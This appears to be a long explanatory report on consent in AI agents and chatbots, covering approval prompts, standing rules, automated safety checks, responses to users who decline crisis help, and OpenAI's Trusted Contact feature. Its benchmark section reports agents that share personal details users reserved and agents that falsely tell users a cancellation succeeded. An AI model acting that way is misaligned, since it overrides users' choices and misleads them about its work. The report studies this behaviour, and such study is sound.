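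The study has other limits. Participants were paid $10 for about 11 minutes, and the tasks used no real money or messages. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people with standing rules after random assignment ended, although the 16 recruited earlier showed an even larger gap.

It is also debatable what counts as a failure. If the agent offers $12 insurance and the user says yes, she has authorized it even if she never requested it, so in that sense the prompt worked. But Yan had also asked participants beforehand what an agent should do in similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant received a prompt for an action they had said an agent should "never" take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, but nearly half of the participants with standing rules did this at least once within 11 minutes, so reconsideration probably doesn't explain every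 approval.

### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan concludes that people had stated a preference without committing to it. By choosing "never", a user decides before the agent acts. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although the option appears between "allow" and "never" on the screen and looks like a cautious compromise.

The clearest case is private information, where both of the agent's actions overreached, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything appropriate. Yet 23 of the 35 participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the agent read their private messages. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% of programmers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. These were different people, but Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would keep to that if an agent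 made a specific request that sounded helpful.

Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because participants did not know which actions were coming and a "never" rule on spending would also have blocked the $35 ride to the airport. Across all four classes, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that people needed. A user can safely commit to a rule only if it is narrow enough for her to foresee what it will block.

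Yan suggests that an agent could offer narrower rules over time. For instance, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, it could propose always allowing messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An agent that learns from a tired user's clicks could turn her inattention into a lasting permission. Asking her to confirm the new rule would partly address this, but it adds another prompt.

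### Reusing consent within limits

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that makes narrow permissions easier to give. For each action, ConLeash works out where the information comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is, and what the action would change. When the user approves an action, she chooses how broadly the approval applies. If she lets the agent search her sales folder, later searches of that folder don't require a prompt, but a search of all her files does, even though both use the same tool. She can also write limits in ordinary language, such as never sending her tax form to anyone, and later approvals don't override them.

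Sixteen people tried ConLeash. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% in the usual interface. With ConLeash, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's actions. Li and colleagues see this as a gain in safety because every lasting permission had a boundary and the agent had to ask again before crossing it.

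That may be right, but the results show only that people will give narrow permissions when the choice is easy. They do not show whether people refuse the right requests when a prompt returns, which is where Yan's participants went wrong. The sample was also small and unusual, with sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of the system's designers watched each session.

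The written limits come closer to real commitment. Participants wrote 48, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, like "don't touch my photos". ConLeash also cannot yet handle time limits, such as "allow this today", so it could not express Dana's overnight hold or her directive's expiry date.

### Do agents obey the rules they are given?

A standing rule protects users only if the agent follows it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as personal agents that book things for a simulated user. Each user had standing instructions, including one to ask before sharing two named personal details, such as a phone number or a health insurance ID.

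In the ordinary version of the tasks, without any pressure from the booking site, the models sent one of these details without asking in 22% of runs. The rate ranged from 3% to 34% between models. In nearly all such cases across the benchmark, the service needed the detail, so the user would have agreed. Still, the agent made a decision the user had reserved for herself, relying on presumed consent when it could have asked.

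The models that followed their users' wishes best tended to ask the fewest unnecessary questions, while some of the weakest asked constantly and still missed required ones. Adding a checklist to the instructions raised the share of fully successful runs by at most nine percentage points. A simple program written for the benchmark asked exactly the required questions and succeeded every time. Ordinary code is therefore a more reliable way to enforce a rule as definite as "ask before sharing my phone number" than a model's judgement.

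In Liu's cancellation tests, the user asked the agent to cancel a subscription, and the company's website offered a discount or a one-month pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, none of the 1,343 runs ended in a discount or pause. Without that instruction, 168 of 1,343 did, almost all of them from three models.

In 184 of the 440 runs where the agent met these offers and failed to cancel, it ended by falsely telling the user that the subscription was cancelled. The smallest model produced 108 of these false reports, and nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. The websites and users were simulated, and Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

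Suppose Dana, while well, tells her assistant to end the monitoring of her messages, but the settings page offers to pause it for a month. If the assistant accepts the pause and reports success, Dana will believe the monitoring has ended when it is due to resume. She can reduce this risk by stating in her directive that revoking permission means ending the monitoring, not pausing it or accepting a substitute. The company should also display the permission's current status in a place that doesn't rely on the assistant's report.

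### Do these results apply to a distressed user?

No experiment seems to have tested prompts or standing rules on people in a mental health crisis, so any conclusion about Dana has to rest on evidence from healthier people doing other things.

Fatigue may matter less for Dana. A programmer can face hundreds of prompts a day, while her assistant might ask about contacting her sister once a year. That question is also easier to understand than a line of code, and the higher rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do engage with questions about something larger. But the same assistant asks her about parcels and calendar invitations all week, and if the question about her sister looks just like those, she may answer it the same way.

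The coding studies also measure a different kind of mistake, which is approving something harmful. Dana could make that mistake by releasing a held payment, but she could also refuse a message that would have helped her. Yan counted refusals of necessary actions and found few, but refusing a ride to the airport is very different from refusing help. A vendor can plant a command that any expert would reject, but there is no established right answer about whether Dana's sister should know.

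The evidence that distressed people click "yes" out of habit is weak. Earlier laboratory work suggested that acute stress makes people rely on habits at the expense of their goals, but Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, found no such effect in two experiments with 129 people. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports two close replications that also failed to reproduce it, but the unstressed participants did not act on their goals either, so the comparison was uninformative. A few minutes of stress in a laboratory is also a poor model of a week of mania.

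The closest evidence on distressed users covers their stated preferences. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Participants with more serious conditions tended to be less likely to want the AI to escalate a crisis. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. A user who is asked "May I text your brother?" may therefore refuse to avoid burdening him, even if she needs his help.

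The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether any one person's preferences change as she gets worse. If they do, a standing rule of "ask" would have the assistant ask her when she is most likely to say no. With spending during mania, the risk is instead that she says yes too readily. Yan's participants, who were not dealing with an episode, approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they had arranged to check. Dana will therefore probably release her own payments during the overnight hold.

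### Can automated review take the place of consent?

If people read prompts this poorly, a model could review the agent's actions for them. Anthropic describes its automated check as a substitute for a human approver, and in October 2026 it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The case for using it to catch dangerous commands is strong, because the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the check's 89% is very large even with a generous allowance for boredom. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He also notes that the check would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

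The objection to automated review is that it replaces the user's decision with the company's. An approval prompt gives someone a chance to spot a danger and also obtains the user's permission. A model may spot dangers better than a tired human, but its approval does not count as the user's consent. Almost everyone agrees about whether to run a command that wipes a company's database, but people disagree about whether a sister should hear of a relapse. Checking that the message to her is accurate and kind does not show whether Dana wants it sent.

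Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a check for risky actions can miss many actions the user did not approve. They replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. Anthropic's check stopped six of them. Most of the rest were ordinary operations in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in a project the user had never mentioned. The comparison favours ConLeash, because Li and colleagues used its definition of a boundary to decide which actions counted. They do not call the result a defect in Anthropic's check, which judges whether an action is risky in general and was never meant to track what a particular user had allowed. All 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash if the two systems disagreed, though they were talking to the people who had built it.

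The objection is weak when a user understands the check and turns it on, because she has delegated the judgement herself. It is stronger when she never changed a default, and stronger still when the matter is personal, because she might reasonably expect the assistant to ask.

A possible middle way is to predict the user's own answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an agent should share in various situations, then trained a system on the answers to predict each person's later choices. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on high-confidence predictions. Relying on the user's preferences instead of the company's is an improvement, but the result is still presumed consent. If someone approves requests out of fatigue, the system will learn to approve them too. The study also covered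 only data sharing, where a wrong guess about sharing a birth date matters less than one about sharing a relapse.

The two jobs could also be divided, so that the automated check can stop an action or refer it to the user, but only the user can grant new permission. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions, and the participants then approved 46% of them. A cautious developer could therefore block such actions until the user changes the scope itself, which takes more thought than tapping to approve. For very sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest asking the user to authenticate, or setting a barrier in ordinary code that the model's reasoning cannot override.

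For Dana, the check could stop her assistant from telling her psychiatrist more than the agreed words. It could not authorize a text to her brother, however harmless the text looked. It also should not block a purchase she makes herself because the company's model flags it as unwise. That would restrict Dana rather than her agent, based on a judgement she never delegated.

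## What should an assistant do when a distressed user declines help?

Suppose Dana writes to her assistant that she wants to die. The assistant has no permission to message anyone else, so it can only talk to her. It gives her the number of a crisis line, and she answers "no thanks". She has declined to call, but it is less clear whether she has also told the assistant to stop urging her to get help.

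### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and is used in Claude's training. It says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

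Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but whatever their instructions, Claude should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life may be at risk. A user who wants to vent without hearing about therapy can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only "if risk indicators are absent".

A user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts therefore cannot turn these suggestions off. But Askell and colleagues do not define a risk indicator. If Dana were sleeping little and spending heavily but had not mentioned suicide, a model with access to her history might treat this as a sign of risk, while another might attribute it to a busy week. They also do not specify how often Claude should repeat a declined suggestion.

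Anthropic explains why Claude should not recommend professional help every time a conversation turns emotional. It thinks that training Claude to do so even when this didn't serve the person might teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The same worry applies to human institutions. For example, a hospital may give every patient the same leaflet more to protect itself than to protect the patient.

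### What "no thanks" refuses

People do not need permission to raise a subject, so the assistant may suggest a crisis line once without asking. How far it may go after that depends on what the user refused. A user who says "No thanks" to a phone number is declining the call, and one who says "Can we talk about something else?" is asking for a break from the subject. "Don't mention helplines again" is a standing rule, and the only one of these replies that plainly covers future suggestions. Dana's request to "step in" did not cover a text to her sister, because she had never mentioned one. An assistant that reads her permission that narrowly would be inconsistent if it treated a polite "no thanks" as a ban on the whole subject.

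Still, a narrow reading does not justify repeating the number ten times. By the third time, the user has understood the offer and answered it, so another repetition adds only pressure. She might give in, but Faden and Beauchamp do not count that as real authorization. She might also stop telling the assistant how she feels. Askell and colleagues rule out some kinds of pressure altogether, including creating false urgency and exploiting a user's emotions, so Claude should not tell her to think what this would do to her mother.

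The assistant has a better reason to bring up help again if the situation changes. For example, if a user says she is tired of everything and declines help, then mentions a plan to kill herself an hour later, her earlier refusal did not cover the plan.

An explicit standing rule from the user is harder to set aside, and the assistant can follow it as long as there is no sign of danger. If the user has spoken of wanting to die, the assistant could agree to stop pressing them to accept help, but tell them that it is worried and will give emergency information if the danger seems to grow.

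### The refusal audit

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond to refusals. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. The script had three stages:

1. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of killing herself, or some intent to act.
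2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, she declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". She declined again after each further recommendation, up to ten times.
3. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, she asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

Nepal and colleagues defined a referral as any recommendation to contact or be near another person, or to contact an outside service. Every conversation contained one, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in persistence, measured as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, at 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

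The level of danger made little difference at this stage. Chatbots persisted through an average of 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed intent to act than when she expressed a wish to be dead. But after the change of subject, the odds of a new referral were about ten times as high for users who had expressed intent.

Even chatbots that kept recommending help rarely tried to find out why the user did not want it. After a refusal, they urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies but asked what stood in the way in only 173 (2%) of those.

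The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and slightly in the Gemini pair, and stayed close to zero in both Claude pairs. Newer models are not necessarily worse in a crisis overall, because a model can become better at offering help and still give up sooner when the user declines it. Transluce, an independent research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed suicide and connected users to human support more often than older ones such as GPT-4o.

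Claude's results are hard to reconcile with its constitution, which lets users turn off suggestions of professional help only when there are no signs of risk. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped these suggestions after one "no thanks", even when the user had expressed intent to act. However, it had already given a referral, and the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. The researchers also used the developer interface without any added instructions, a setting in which the constitution tells Claude to assume that it is probably talking to a developer.

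According to Anthropic, Claude's consumer app also has a separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner with helplines. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in March that Claude gave crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. That was six months before the audit, so the models may have differed. Transluce found that, apart from such banners, consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, so it would be unwise to assume that the app solves the problem.

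### Why neither extreme is shown to be right

The audit can't show whether Claude or Gemini came closer to the right amount of persistence. Its users were simulated, so it could record referrals but not whether anyone called a crisis line, told a friend or survived.

Giving up after one refusal is hard to defend. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis-line details while searching online about suicide then called. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help. An assistant should therefore expect a first refusal, which is weak evidence about whether the person could still accept help.

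The case for repeatedly recommending help is also weak. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always recommended it, but after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as persistent, with an average of 8.17, but asked about safety in 90.7%. Repeated recommendations therefore don't guarantee that a chatbot will check on the user. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards it but have not, on average, changed their behaviour.

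Repeating a recommendation to seek help can miss what the user is struggling to do. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has written that the chatbot urged Rottenberg to seek professional help. Rottenberg already had a therapist but had not managed to tell the therapist about these thoughts, and another recommendation to find professional help would not have made that easier.

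The audit's persistence measure also counts one promising response as giving up. If a chatbot responded to a refusal by asking what worried the user about calling, but didn't recommend the call again, the script counted it as having stopped. A low score can therefore mean that a chatbot dropped the subject or that it tried a different approach.

More worryingly, many of the chatbots with low scores presented themselves as the user's support. Persistence and this behaviour were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and after the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The script may have encouraged such replies, since in one refusal the user said the chatbot was the only one they could talk to. But a real user might well write the same thing, and a friend who heard it would probably want to help them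 find someone else as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists supporting users' real-world relationships among the company's goals for its models.

### What people at risk want

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 people who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were currently in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so lack of access to care does not explain why most of them used AI. 62.4% had not wanted to burden anyone, and 53.0% had worried about being judged or misunderstood. Only 30.7% said that professional support was unaffordable, and 29.2% that it was not available soon enough. More than a quarter had not thought their problem serious enough for a professional.

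Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They then ranked six responses:

- show standard crisis resources immediately;
- acknowledge what the person said, then show those resources;
- connect the person to a human immediately;
- ask a few questions about safety and context, then give more tailored resources;
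- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options;
- continue the conversation, and give resources only if the person asks or is clearly in immediate danger.

People gave the highest overall ranking to acknowledging the user and then showing resources. They disagreed most about immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

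Varadarajan and colleagues then compared the average rank of the first three responses, which rely on resources or a handoff to a human, with that of the last three, which rely more on conversation. A positive score means that participants preferred resources or a handoff. The score was +1.30 among people who had no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who did, and +0.07 among people with two or more risk markers.

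A score of +0.07 is almost exactly neutral, so the people at highest risk had, on average, no clear preference for or against resources or human contact, while other participants clearly preferred them. The question was about a first disclosure, so the answers do not show how often participants would want a chatbot to try again after a refusal.

The type of help an assistant suggests may matter too. Participants whose AI had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted after a conversation (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional.

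The survey does not show that suggesting a friend causes people to contact one. People with close friends have someone to contact, and they probably also mention those friends more, which gives the AI more reason to suggest them. Participants recalled a year of conversations in a single survey, so the researchers could not establish whether the suggestion came before the contact. Someone might also tell the AI that she plans to call her brother, and later remember its encouragement as a suggestion. An experiment could settle this by randomly varying which kind of help the AI suggests first.

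### Should illness count against a preference?

The people most likely to need a crisis response were the least keen on resources or a handoff. One reading is that their preferences deserve the most weight. Many have lived through a suicidal crisis, and some know what happened the last time they told someone. About a fifth of all participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to look after him during a hospital stay. A doctor who learned of this would have to solve it as a practical problem, not treat it as a symptom. If companies design crisis responses around what people who are well would want, those at risk may learn to hide what they are thinking.

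On the other reading, illness shapes the preference. Someone who believes her family would be better off without her may see a call to her brother as one more burden on him. If the belief comes from depression, an assistant that defers to her refusal is acting on a symptom of her illness. She might later be grateful that someone persisted. In the British survey, most of the people with bipolar disorder endorsed having others override their refusals during an episode.

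The survey doesn't show which of these readings is right. A better test would be to ask the same people during a crisis and again after it. Two details favour the first reading. The risk markers covered the past 12 months, so many participants were probably not in a crisis when they answered. Most were also already in treatment, so they were not rejecting help in general. But 43.1% of all participants had serious distress in the past month, which may have affected some answers.

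Even if illness has influenced a distressed user's decision to decline help, she may still have the capacity to refuse, and an assistant can rarely establish from a chat that she lacks it. The assistant should therefore treat the refusal as her own decision when it talks to her. The possibility that illness influenced her is a reason to keep talking and not to treat her first answer as final, but it does not by itself justify alerting someone she has not named.

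### Asking about obstacles instead of repeating the offer

People already use two methods that avoid both extremes. One is gatekeeper training, which prepares people such as teachers and neighbours to respond to someone who may be suicidal. In a well-known programme called Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), the helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and then connects them to it. Nepal and colleagues explain that persuasion here focuses on understanding what keeps the person from seeking help and solving those problems with them. It also aims to connect the person to others rather than make the helper their main support.

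Motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, assumes that people often have mixed feelings about change. Arguing for one side tends to make them defend the other. So the counsellor asks what they already think, asks permission before giving advice, and then asks what they make of it. This is meant to help them voice their own reasons for changing.

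A gatekeeper has the fixed goal of getting the person to help and treats "no" as an obstacle to work through, while a motivational interviewer treats it as information about one side of the person's mixed feelings and responds with curiosity. An assistant can borrow the gatekeeper's direct question about suicide and the interviewer's habit of asking permission. For example, it could say, "That's fine, you don't have to call. Can I ask what puts you off?" If the user agrees, they have consented to the next part of the conversation, and the assistant no longer has to guess whether "no thanks" also meant no to talking further. If they say no again, the refusal is much clearer.

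Her answer would also show what might help. If she does not want to burden her brother, the assistant could help her write two lines asking whether he has time to talk. If she fears that a call will put her in hospital, it could explain what the crisis line does and when it might involve emergency services, without promising that it won't. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest similar steps, including rehearsing a difficult request. They warn that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe, because the person it suggests could be someone the user fears.

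Neither method has strong evidence for this use. In 2008 Peter Wyman and colleagues published a randomized trial of QPR in 32 American schools. Training improved the staff's knowledge and confidence, but students who had attempted suicide were less willing than others to talk to adults about their distress. Assistants face a similar problem, since better-trained helpers cannot do much for people who do not approach them.

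The early evidence for motivational interviewing came mostly from people with drinking problems. In Miller and colleagues' 1993 trial of 42 problem drinkers, a confrontational style provoked more resistance than a listening style. Clients whose therapists confronted them more were also drinking more a year later. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, and therapists may have confronted the most resistant clients more. Suicidal people also have less time to work through mixed feelings than people trying to drink less over the next year.

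These methods are worth trying partly because they place little burden on the user. Askell and colleagues recommend that Claude imagine everyone who might send a particular message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Among a thousand people who mention wanting to die and then say "no thanks" to help, some will be exhausted and in no immediate danger, and a few may have a plan for that night. Repeating the offer ten times would irritate most of them, but dropping the subject would leave those few without support. Asking whether they are safe and what puts them off getting help would be reasonable for nearly all of them.

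### A clause for Dana

Dana could settle part of this while she is well by adding a clause to her directive:

If I decline help, ask me once whether I am safe and once why I declined. Suggest my friend Priya before you suggest a helpline, unless I am in immediate danger. Don't repeat a suggestion that night unless I tell you something new that worries you. You may raise it again the next day.

The clause permits the assistant to continue after the user's first "no", so it doesn't have to infer that permission. It also protects her from nagging. She can name Priya because she knows which friend would take the news calmly, which the assistant could easily misjudge. The clause only permits the assistant to suggest Priya. Contacting Priya would require a separate arrangement, such as an alert to a named person.

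The clause would be harder to enforce than to write. Ordinary code could count how often the assistant gives the same phone number, but a model would have to decide whether Dana had said something new and worrying. An overly cautious model will treat every sad remark as new and keep returning to the helpline, while one that is too relaxed may miss the remark that mattered. The company should therefore test the assistant on long conversations in which the user refuses help, changes the subject and later mentions a plan. The assistant should then give emergency information again, no matter how many times the user has declined it.

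## How does a company alert someone the user has chosen?

Dana's directive covers late nights and heavy spending, but it doesn't allow her assistant to message her sister or her friend Priya if she tells the assistant she wants to die. OpenAI designed Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature launched in May 2026, for situations like this.

### From nomination to alert

Trusted Contact works like this:

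1. *Nomination.* The user opens the settings, enters one person's name and email address, adds a phone number if she likes, and ticks a consent box. Both people must be adults, which means 18 or over in most countries and 19 in South Korea.
2. *Acceptance.* The contact gets an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI tells the user so that she can choose someone else.
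3. *Detection.* Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
4. *Warning.* ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact. It encourages her to get in touch with them herself and suggests ways to begin.
5. *Review.* A small team of trained people reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.
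6. *Alert.* If the reviewers are also concerned, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. It mentions that suicide came up and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the conversation.

The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can leave.

OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, its main help page on the feature, that it will not send the conversation to reviewers or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning. This rules out secret alerts, at least as a matter of policy.

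OpenAI has described the trigger in two ways. Its launch post said that the feature responds when someone may have discussed harming themselves, and that the alert would mention self-harm. The June and August versions of its help page refer only to suicide. The difference matters to someone who cuts herself to cope with distress and has no wish to die. Her contact might be alerted under the launch post's wording, but probably not under the help page's. The help page is newer and more detailed, so it is the better guide to what happens now. But anyone who enrolled after reading the launch post agreed to something broader, and OpenAI should tell those users which description is right.

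### What the user authorizes

With Trusted Contact, a user authorizes in advance every alert that fits OpenAI's description. She lets OpenAI's staff read a flagged conversation to decide whether to send an alert, and lets the company tell one person she has named that suicide came up.

Asking the user to choose someone to alert is a much better way to request consent than a line in the terms of service about "steps to support your wellbeing". The user knows who will receive the alert and roughly what they will learn, and she can read a sample beforehand. By Manson and O'Neill's standard, she can tell which duty she is waiving, namely the company's duty to keep that information to itself.

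Dana knows much less about when an alert will be sent. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* describes a setup form with fields for the contact's details and a box for consent, but no setting for the trigger. Dana could not ask for an alert after a week without sleep, or limit alerts to nights when she mentions a plan. OpenAI decides what counts as a serious safety concern, and its help pages give no examples of conversations that would or would not qualify. Two users who tick the same box may therefore be agreeing to different things, if one imagines that only a stated plan would set off an alert and the other expects one after any dark joke.

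OpenAI also warns that no system is perfect and that an alert may not reflect what the user is feeling. It does not say how often alerts are mistaken. Under the standard in *Canterbury*, users should probably be able to find that out before they enrol.

### Objecting after the warning

Dana's directive has the assistant message her psychiatrist at the same time as it tells Dana. Trusted Contact warns the user first, so she can call her friend before the company does, which is probably the best outcome for both of them. But the warning also gives her time to try to prevent the alert.

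OpenAI's help pages don't mention a button for cancelling an alert after the warning. The user could remove her contact in the settings, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether that stops a review already under way. It also doesn't explain whether typing "please don't tell him" has any effect.

Whether OpenAI sends the alert when the user objects determines what kind of permission she has given. She is presumed to have capacity, and a capable adult's refusal usually overrides her earlier agreement. If OpenAI sends the alert anyway, it is treating her permission as a self-binding directive, although she never agreed that anyone could ignore a later "no". If any objection cancels the alert, the feature will fail many of the people it is meant to help, because someone who feels like a burden is likely to object.

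OpenAI could avoid guessing by adding a question to the setup form: "If you object after we warn you, should we still tell Priya?" A "yes" would let the company override someone who may well have capacity, which is the main worry about self-binding directives in psychiatry. But a short message to a friend the user picked is a far smaller intrusion than a compulsory hospital stay, so it seems reasonable to let people agree to it without requiring two clinicians to examine them first.

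### Removing the contact in a crisis

When a user removes her contact, OpenAI sends that person a brief notice without giving a reason. The reason may be innocent, but a friend who receives the notice at two in the morning may guess that something is wrong. The friend might then call the user, even if she removed the contact because she wanted nobody to know.

Removal is also slow to reverse. If she changes her mind, she must send a new invitation, and the feature stays off until her friend accepts. The same happens if she only wants to correct a phone number.

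Letting users remove a chosen contact immediately is safer than making removal take effect after a day or two. A delay could protect people who remove a contact in despair, but it could seriously harm someone who has just left a violent partner and needs to remove him immediately. The company cannot tell these two users apart from a change in the settings.

The violent partner could interfere earlier, when she chooses her contact. He might press her to name him, or fill in the form on her phone and accept the invitation himself. If she later tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because of how he treats her, he gets the alert. The alert includes no transcript, so he would not see what she had written about him, but he would learn that she had been confiding in a chatbot. The warning gives her a chance to remove him, but OpenAI would notify him of the removal.

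OpenAI advises users to choose someone they feel comfortable being honest with. This advice does not help a user whose choice, and therefore consent, was not voluntary. The reviewers are better placed to protect such a user because they read the conversation before any alert is sent. OpenAI's help pages do not mention an exception for a contact who appears dangerous. They should include one, and OpenAI should tell users about it when they enrol.

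### What the contact takes on

The contact agrees to check in, listen and help the user find more support. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, they are not expected to act as a counsellor and are not responsible for keeping the user safe. The page's advice includes asking directly about suicide and avoiding remarks like "Think about how much it would hurt me".

It also says that if the user does not answer, the contact should try another way of reaching her and can consider asking another trusted person to check on her. If the contact believes she may be in immediate danger, they should call the emergency services.

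This is sensible advice, but it means that several people can learn of an alert sent to one. The short message makes that more likely because, although it protects the user's privacy, the contact can't tell from it whether she mentioned an old thought or a plan for tonight. If she then doesn't answer the phone, the contact may worry and call her parents or the police, who may come to her door even though she authorized only one message to one person.

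OpenAI recommends that the two people talk before the user sends the invitation, and suggests questions such as what kind of check-in would work. Dana could use that conversation to tell Priya who else may know, and to mention that her own phone is often off while she sleeps. A company could not settle such details with a form. Each account can have only one trusted contact, so if Priya is on a long flight, the alert waits on her phone and nobody else receives one. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety.

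A contact who wants to leave has to write to OpenAI's support team, and removal can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. A friend who can no longer cope might receive another alert during that wait, although the user can end the arrangement in a minute. Declining the invitation is easier. OpenAI tells the user only that the person is unable to take the role at this time, and the user cannot invite them again.

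OpenAI also has to justify holding the contact's personal data, which it gets from the user before the contact has agreed to anything. In countries where the law requires a stated basis, it relies on its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features and protecting people's life and health. This basis lets an organization use personal data without consent if it has a good reason that the person's own interests don't outweigh. For rare emergencies in which somebody could die or be badly hurt, OpenAI also cites "vital interests".

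The feature does not start until the friend taps "Accept", but that tap is not OpenAI's legal basis for using the friend's data. The friend can object by declining or leaving. The alert reveals something about the user's health, which European law protects more strictly, and the consent box probably matters much more for that information.

### NPR's search for the feature

Trusted Contact can help people only if they set it up in time, and many may not know it exists. When Rhitu Chatterjee, a health correspondent at NPR, checked in September 2026, neither she, her editor, nor several other ChatGPT users they asked had ever received a notice about the feature.

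Her colleague Megan Lim, who had never used ChatGPT, then installed the app and created an account. Nothing during sign-up mentioned Trusted Contact. Lim had chosen a voice, and she asked the chatbot directly whether it had such a feature. It replied that it did not see one and suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Only when Chatterjee insisted did it confirm that the feature existed and explain that users had to turn it on in the settings. (OpenAI's help page from August invited users to ask ChatGPT how to manage the feature.)

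OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that Trusted Contact is not available in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company is working on it. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

A suggestion at that moment comes late, because the user would still have to choose someone, enter their details and wait for them to accept, which might take minutes or a week. If that person is asleep, the feature will do nothing that night. The user would also be making a decision about privacy while in distress, when her capacity and understanding are most open to doubt. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before any emergency would be ideal.

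Other experts saw some promise. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In her organization's focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts had wanted to choose a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". They already attended peer support groups, so they knew how talking to someone could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe that they burden others, and she doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief or help them pick a suitable contact as a trained clinician would.

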